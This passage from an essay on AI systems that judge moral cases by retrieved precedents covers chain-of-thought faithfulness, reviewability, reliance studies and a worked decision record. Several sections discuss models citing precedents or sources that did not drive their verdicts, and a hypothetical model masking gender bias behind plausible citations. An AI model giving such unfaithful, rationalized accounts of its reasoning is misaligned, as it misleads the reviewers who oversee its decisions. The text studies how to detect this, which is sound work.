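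Another way to look for rationalization is to cut the reasoning short. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes stopping models partway through their reasoning and asking for an answer. If a model already gives the same answer it would give after reasoning in full, it probably decided before writing the rest. For Mara's case, testers could stop the model just before it first mentions the birthday case. But the model has read all the precedents before it starts writing, so an early verdict wouldn't rule out their influence.

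The paired questions would be easier to adapt. Researchers could give a model the same precedents with two accounts of the cancelled lift, one told by Mara and one by the friend, that contain the same facts. Suppose the model follows the birthday case in Mara's account but not in the friend's, and its stated reason is that Mara was helping a parent, not a child. That can't be the real reason, because she was helping a parent in both accounts.

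## Whether retrieved precedents make decisions easier to review

A model can reach a good verdict that nobody can check. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) took the idea of reviewability from English administrative law, under which courts examine decisions by public bodies. Those courts treat a decision as a process that includes what happens before it and the effects that follow. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want organisations to keep records at every stage, including why they adopted a system, because explaining how the model works would miss the many faults that lie outside it. They also warn that too much information can hide a fault, just as too little can.

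For a system that retrieves precedents, the argument for reviewability has four premises:

1. The rulings in the case base deserve to be followed.
2. The search brings up the relevant cases, including those that point the other way.
3. The cited cases drove the verdict.
4. Reviewers can check the comparison between the new case and the cited ones, and they do.

If all four are true, a reviewer who reads Mara's verdict and the birthday case knows the real grounds for the decision and can test them fairly. Any one of the four can be false even if the other three are true.

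### Building a case base with experts and the public

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the University of Washington team's method with one of its 33 starting cases, in which the owner of a mobile game company sells users' data and asks an AI for a legal strategy. Lawyers thought it mattered whether the advertisers in the games also collect data, so GPT-4 wrote three variants, in which the advertisers collect no data, collect it separately, or share it with the company. Members of the public would rate five kinds of reply to each variant, from a warning message to specific advice, for appropriateness and harm. A ruling in this collection is therefore about how an AI should answer, not whether the company behaved well.

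Feng and colleagues accept that some cases make weak precedents, because people don't care much about the outcome or the description lacks a key fact. They were still looking for a way to tell when a case had enough ratings. An average rating can also hide disagreement. If ten people all rate a reply 3 out of 5, the average is the same as when five rate it 1 and five rate it 5. A case base should keep the individual ratings so that reviewers can see the difference.

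Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) describe the workshops with lawyers in detail in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But*. Twenty legal experts, nearly all based in the United States, met online in seven small groups in August 2023, though Feng and colleagues count six workshops. Each expert saw 20 of the 33 queries, picked two to four, and chose suitable replies from seven types, ranging from a content warning to a recommended course of action. The groups then discussed their choices for about half an hour.

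The discussions produced 25 considerations, including the stakes and the lack of confidentiality. The experts agreed much less about what an AI should do. Nobody chose the content warning and few chose to recommend actions, but Cheong and colleagues found only "limited consensus" on the options between those extremes. Some experts opposed any use of language models for legal questions. Experts who used AI more in their own lives were more open to detailed, tailored answers, so a different group of lawyers might have produced different rulings.

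Twenty experts each chose two to four queries, which gives 40 to 80 choices in total and an average of 1.2 to 2.4 experts per query. That is enough experts to collect considerations, the purpose of the workshops, but too few to settle how an AI should answer any particular query.

### Outdated, biased and conflicting rulings

A sceptic can object that moral questions often have no single right answer, so no ruling deserves to be followed. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, make a related criticism of research on models' moral competence. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as expert or crowd opinion, and only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable.

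But when several rulings would be reasonable, a community can adopt one as a precedent so that its members know what to expect. That ruling deserves to be followed if it is reasonable, the people who made it had the standing to do so, and someone can correct it.

Correction matters because the reasons for a ruling can stop applying. Several of the lawyers' considerations were about weaknesses of AI in 2023, such as inventing court cases, and Cheong and colleagues expected these to change as the technology improved. A ruling that an AI should refuse because of such a weakness would need to be reviewed today. The practices that express a value can also change, or even reverse, while the value stays the same, as Caputo points out, drawing on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. For example, some people show piety by covering their heads and others by uncovering them. An old ruling about the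 practice could then work against the value it was meant to protect.

Bias can enter before anyone makes a ruling, when someone chooses which features of a case count. Caputo, following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues that any two cases are alike and unlike in endless ways, so this choice shapes every later comparison. In the Washington team's design, experts make the choice, which leaves out the views of groups not represented among them. Caputo would start instead with principles that the public has chosen, such as fairness. A model would write situations that test each principle, and people would judge whether the outcome was fair. If people who began from different principles reached the same answer, the case would be a firm precedent even if they never agreed on the reason. But the public may overlook features that lawyers know are important, such as which state the user lives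 in.

When rulings conflict, the system needs a rule for deciding which to follow. One option is *jurisprudence constante*, a doctrine that Caputo mentions as worth exploring for AI. In some civil law systems, which rely mainly on written codes, a line of decisions gains authority only after courts have decided many similar cases the same way. A case base could likewise give more weight to a long run of matching rulings than to the nearest single case. The rulings would have to be independent of each other, and those on the three variants of the game company's query would not be.

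Someone must also have the power to overrule precedents. Caputo cites *Dobbs*, the 2022 case in which the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. The majority said that following precedent is a norm but not an absolute command, while the dissenting justices accused the majority of abandoning that norm. Congress can also override a court's decision by passing a law, except on constitutional questions. Caputo argues that a system built on cases needs similar outside oversight. Feng and colleagues want experts and the public to keep updating the collection, but they don't specify whose view prevails when the two groups disagree.

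The first premise is therefore much easier to defend for a profession or forum that can revise its own rulings than for everyday morality, where nobody has the authority to overrule Reddit users' judgment of a broken promise.

### Finding cases on both sides

A reviewer who sees only the cited case can't tell whether a better one exists. Rauch and Weber's search recovered the engineering board's own citations at 3 to 8 times the random rate, but it could still have missed many of them. A moderator checking a model's verdict has no opposing lawyer with a reason to look for the missing case, as there would be in court.

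Asking the system for a fuller record solves only part of the problem, because a record written only by the party under audit can't establish that it is complete. Zhao and colleagues showed this in work on audits of AI agents, and Brandes (2026) relies on their result in *Record Sufficiency*, a study of what records of decisions should contain.

One practical solution is to search twice, once for the nearest cases and once for the nearest cases with the opposite ruling. SOLAR and HYPO both did something similar. For Mara, the reviewer would see the birthday case and the airport case side by side, whichever one the model preferred. The system could also report how the nearest 50 cases were decided. If 47 of them went against the verdict, a reviewer would have reason to doubt the one the model cited.

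Letting the people affected search the case base would also help, since Mara's friend has a motive to find cases that the model missed. But no search can find a ruling that nobody has made. If a forum has never considered a driver with a sick parent, the nearest opposing case may be a poor match, and the reviewer needs to know that too.

### Reasons given at the time of the decision

Experiments on factual questions have found models citing sources they didn't use. Nobody seems to have run a full set of such tests on retrieved moral precedents, so the third premise is unproven for most systems.

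Courts have long distrusted reasons given after a decision. Brandes describes a rule of American administrative law under which judges reviewing an agency's decision can consider only the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency can explain those grounds further but can't add new ones. This rule offers less protection against unfaithful citations from a language model, which can produce a citation along with its verdict. The citation would meet the timing requirement even if the model would have reached the same verdict without it.

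Defenders can reply that the problem is avoidable. A system can let the selected precedents vote on the verdict, so that the cited cases do determine it, although the model may have selected cases that support the answer it would have given anyway. If the model instead decides freely, the system can rerun the case without the precedents and store the result, so that a reviewer can see whether the verdict changes.

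The reruns are valuable because they come from outside the model's own account. Brandes uses "fidelity" to mean that a record describes its decision truthfully, and argues that nobody can establish this from the record alone. Brandes wrote a record of a disputed decision, then changed a dissenting vote in it to agreement. The false version passed all four automatic checks Brandes had designed. Only a comparison with a log that someone else kept would have exposed the change.

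### What reviewers do with citations

No published study appears to have tested whether retrieved moral precedents help people catch bad verdicts. The nearest evidence comes from factual tasks, where citations sometimes help people find errors and sometimes just make them more trusting.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions after reading an AI's answer. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers made some of the AI's answers wrong and varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

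| What came with the AI's answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Agreement with the wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Sources alone made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, while explanations made them more likely to accept both. A model that cites a precedent and argues from it resembles the condition in the last row, where agreement with wrong answers was only 1.3 points lower than with no support. When answers came with sources, people opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. Sources also raised people's confidence when the AI was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

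People did better when an explanation contradicted itself. One wrong answer included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million of the continent's 430 million, which is about half. A bad comparison between two moral cases will seldom be that obvious.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, measured trust rather than accuracy. In their study, 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Some participants unknowingly received random citations, taken from other people's questions. Ding and colleagues report that even these raised trust, but their regression puts the increase at only about 0.13 points, which could easily be due to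 chance. Relevant citations raised trust about three times as much, so people could partly tell the two kinds apart.

However, participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). Checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation number to see a web address. People who checked tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because doubt had led them to check.

Specialists may not be much more thorough. Interviews in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) suggest that procedures for reviewing academic work place little emphasis on checking citations, even though the participants had growing reasons to distrust citations.

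How a system displays its evidence matters. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that people often leave links unopened but engage more with evidence built into the page, for example under a dropdown button. In two experiments in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people saw claims about data with citations that opened the relevant steps of the analysis in a floating window. Compared with no explanation, the citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate.

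*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested the task closest to a reviewer's job. Participants checked details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had made about 30% of the details wrong. Some participants had the full article, some had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and some had an explanation from a language model. People given the paragraphs judged the details about as accurately as those given the full article, and did so faster. People given the explanations were also fast, but they missed more errors. The researchers had told the explaining model to justify the answer it was given, which is much like asking a model to defend its own verdict. These results favour showing reviewers the text of a precedent over a model's summary of why it applies.

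A precedent is also an example, and studies disagree about whether examples help people judge an AI's advice. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations* (2023) found that people made more accurate decisions when they saw similar examples than when they saw the features the AI had weighed. The examples included cases the AI had got wrong, and seeing these discouraged people from relying on it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that high-quality examples can persuade people to accept bad advice. It cites work by Morrison and colleagues in which experts were more easily misled by correct examples attached to wrong recommendations.

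The two findings are compatible. Readers take a poor example as a warning and a good one as reassurance, and a precedent search is designed to find good ones. A system could give reviewers back some of that warning by having the model judge each retrieved case without seeing its ruling. If the model gets the birthday and airport cases wrong, a reviewer has reason to doubt its verdict on Mara.

The most important factor may be whether a precedent saves the reviewer effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations helped people reject wrong answers when checking the explanation was much easier than doing the task alone. Most people can judge a cancelled lift in a minute, so reading three past cases could take longer than deciding afresh. For an engineer with a question about AI-generated designs, a pointer to the right paragraph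 of an old opinion might save an hour. Precedents should therefore help reviewers most when cases are long and rules specialised.

Unlike all of these tasks, ethical decisions often have no known answer. A direct test could still include verdicts with clear errors, such as one that excuses someone by citing an emergency case when the person had no emergency. Researchers should also show some reviewers the nearest opposing case, and count how many sound verdicts reviewers reject.

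### Using an unfaithful citation to compare cases

Even if the birthday case had no effect on Mara's verdict, the citation gives a reviewer a standard. If an emergency excused the guest, it should also excuse Mara and the next person in the same position. If another driver cancels because a parent has had a stroke, pays for a taxi and receives the verdict "wrong", the reviewer can compare the two decisions and ask what justifies the difference, without knowing what happened inside the model.

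The best answer to sceptics is that retrieved precedents make a model's decisions easier to review. This argument has support in law, where other courts and the public cannot see judges' private motives and so assess the reasons they publish. It also fits the advice of Snoswell and colleagues, who recommend testing models for consistency and reasonableness rather than for agreement with one supposedly correct answer. Only 28 of the 69 papers they surveyed measured consistency.

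But comparing cases this way can't do everything a faithful citation can. If a board overrules the birthday case, a model that never relied on it will keep clearing people like Mara, and only its citation will change. For the same reason, the citation is a poor guide to what the model will do next.

An unfaithful citation can also hide the real cause of a verdict. In a hypothetical example, a model judges 100 fathers and 100 mothers who broke promises in matching circumstances, and clears 80 of the fathers but only 60 of the mothers. A large case base contains rulings both ways, so the model can cite a plausible precedent for every verdict. A reviewer who reads each decision separately may find nothing wrong. The bias shows up only when someone compares the two groups, and the plausible citations may make that comparison seem unnecessary.

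### One decision record under review

Brandes proposes that a person with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it and challenge it. Brandes uses these four requirements to derive ten questions that a record should answer, including what material the decision-maker considered, what the decision does not establish and where to object.

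Brandes also used the questions to assess 25 real statements from 25 online platforms. EU law requires these platforms to explain their moderation decisions in a public database. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. None included a way to challenge the decision, but the database has no field for that information, which platforms must give to the affected user. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with the French word for "empty", so requiring an entry doesn't guarantee an answer.

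Here is an invented record for Mara's case, which the system decided with three retrieved cases:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Facts judged | Mara's full account, as the model read it |
| Decided by | The model, with its name and version; no person approved the verdict |
| Case base | Version 12 |
| Search | Name and version of the embedding program; k = 3 |
| Retrieved cases | Airport, "wrong", 0.96; birthday, "not wrong", 0.80; drill, "wrong", 0.60 |
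| Followed | Birthday, because an emergency forced a late cancellation |
| Rejected | Airport, because the driver had no emergency; drill, because nobody cancelled anything |
| Verdict | Not wrong |
| Same prompt, ten more runs | "Not wrong" in 10 |
| No precedents, ten runs | "Not wrong" in 10 |
| Birthday ruling reversed, ten runs | "Not wrong" in 9 |
| Not decided | Whether Mara owes the friend an apology |
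| Challenge | Either person can send new facts to a named reviewer |

Ordinary software should write every entry it can, including the scores, the version numbers and the results of the reruns. The model has to supply its reasons for following or rejecting cases, and reviewers should trust those entries least. Mara and the friend could receive a shorter version, in line with Cobbe and colleagues' warning about too much information. Brandes has not tested whether such records help people review decisions better.

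Suppose the friend objects that Mara had also cancelled on them a month earlier. The reviewer starts with the facts and finds that Mara's account left this out, so the model could not have considered it.

Next, the reviewer checks the case base. Version 13 had come out the day before the decision, and the system had used version 12. The new version added a concert case, in which a singer cancelled on the same organiser twice at short notice, the second time because a brother was in hospital. The ruling was "wrong". The concert case has the embedding (5, 12), so its similarity to Mara's case is

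(3 × 5 + 4 × 12) / (5 × 13) = 63/65 ≈ 0.97.

It would have ranked first and pushed the drill case off the list.

The reviewer then applies Horty's test to both of the closest precedents:

| | Birthday ("not wrong") | Concert ("wrong") | Mara's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons to excuse | Emergency | Emergency | Emergency, substitute |
| Reasons to blame | Late notice | Late notice, repeated cancellation | Late notice, repeated cancellation |

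The birthday case doesn't settle the matter because of the repeated cancellation, and the concert case doesn't because Mara paid for a taxi and the singer offered no substitute. A reviewer could follow or distinguish either precedent without contradicting the case base.

The reviewer decides the case personally instead of sending it back to the model with the missing facts and the concert case, because the model might well return the same verdict with a different citation. The model cleared Mara in all ten runs without precedents and in nine of ten with the birthday ruling reversed, so there is no sign that the cited case affected the verdict.

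The reviewer clears Mara again, reasoning that the taxi made up for the second cancellation by getting the friend to the airport. The friend may think an apology and a taxi fare are not enough, and can appeal to the board that maintains the case base. If the ruling stands, it enters version 14 of the case base with the reviewer's name and reason, and becomes a precedent for later cases in which someone cancels twice and pays for a taxi.
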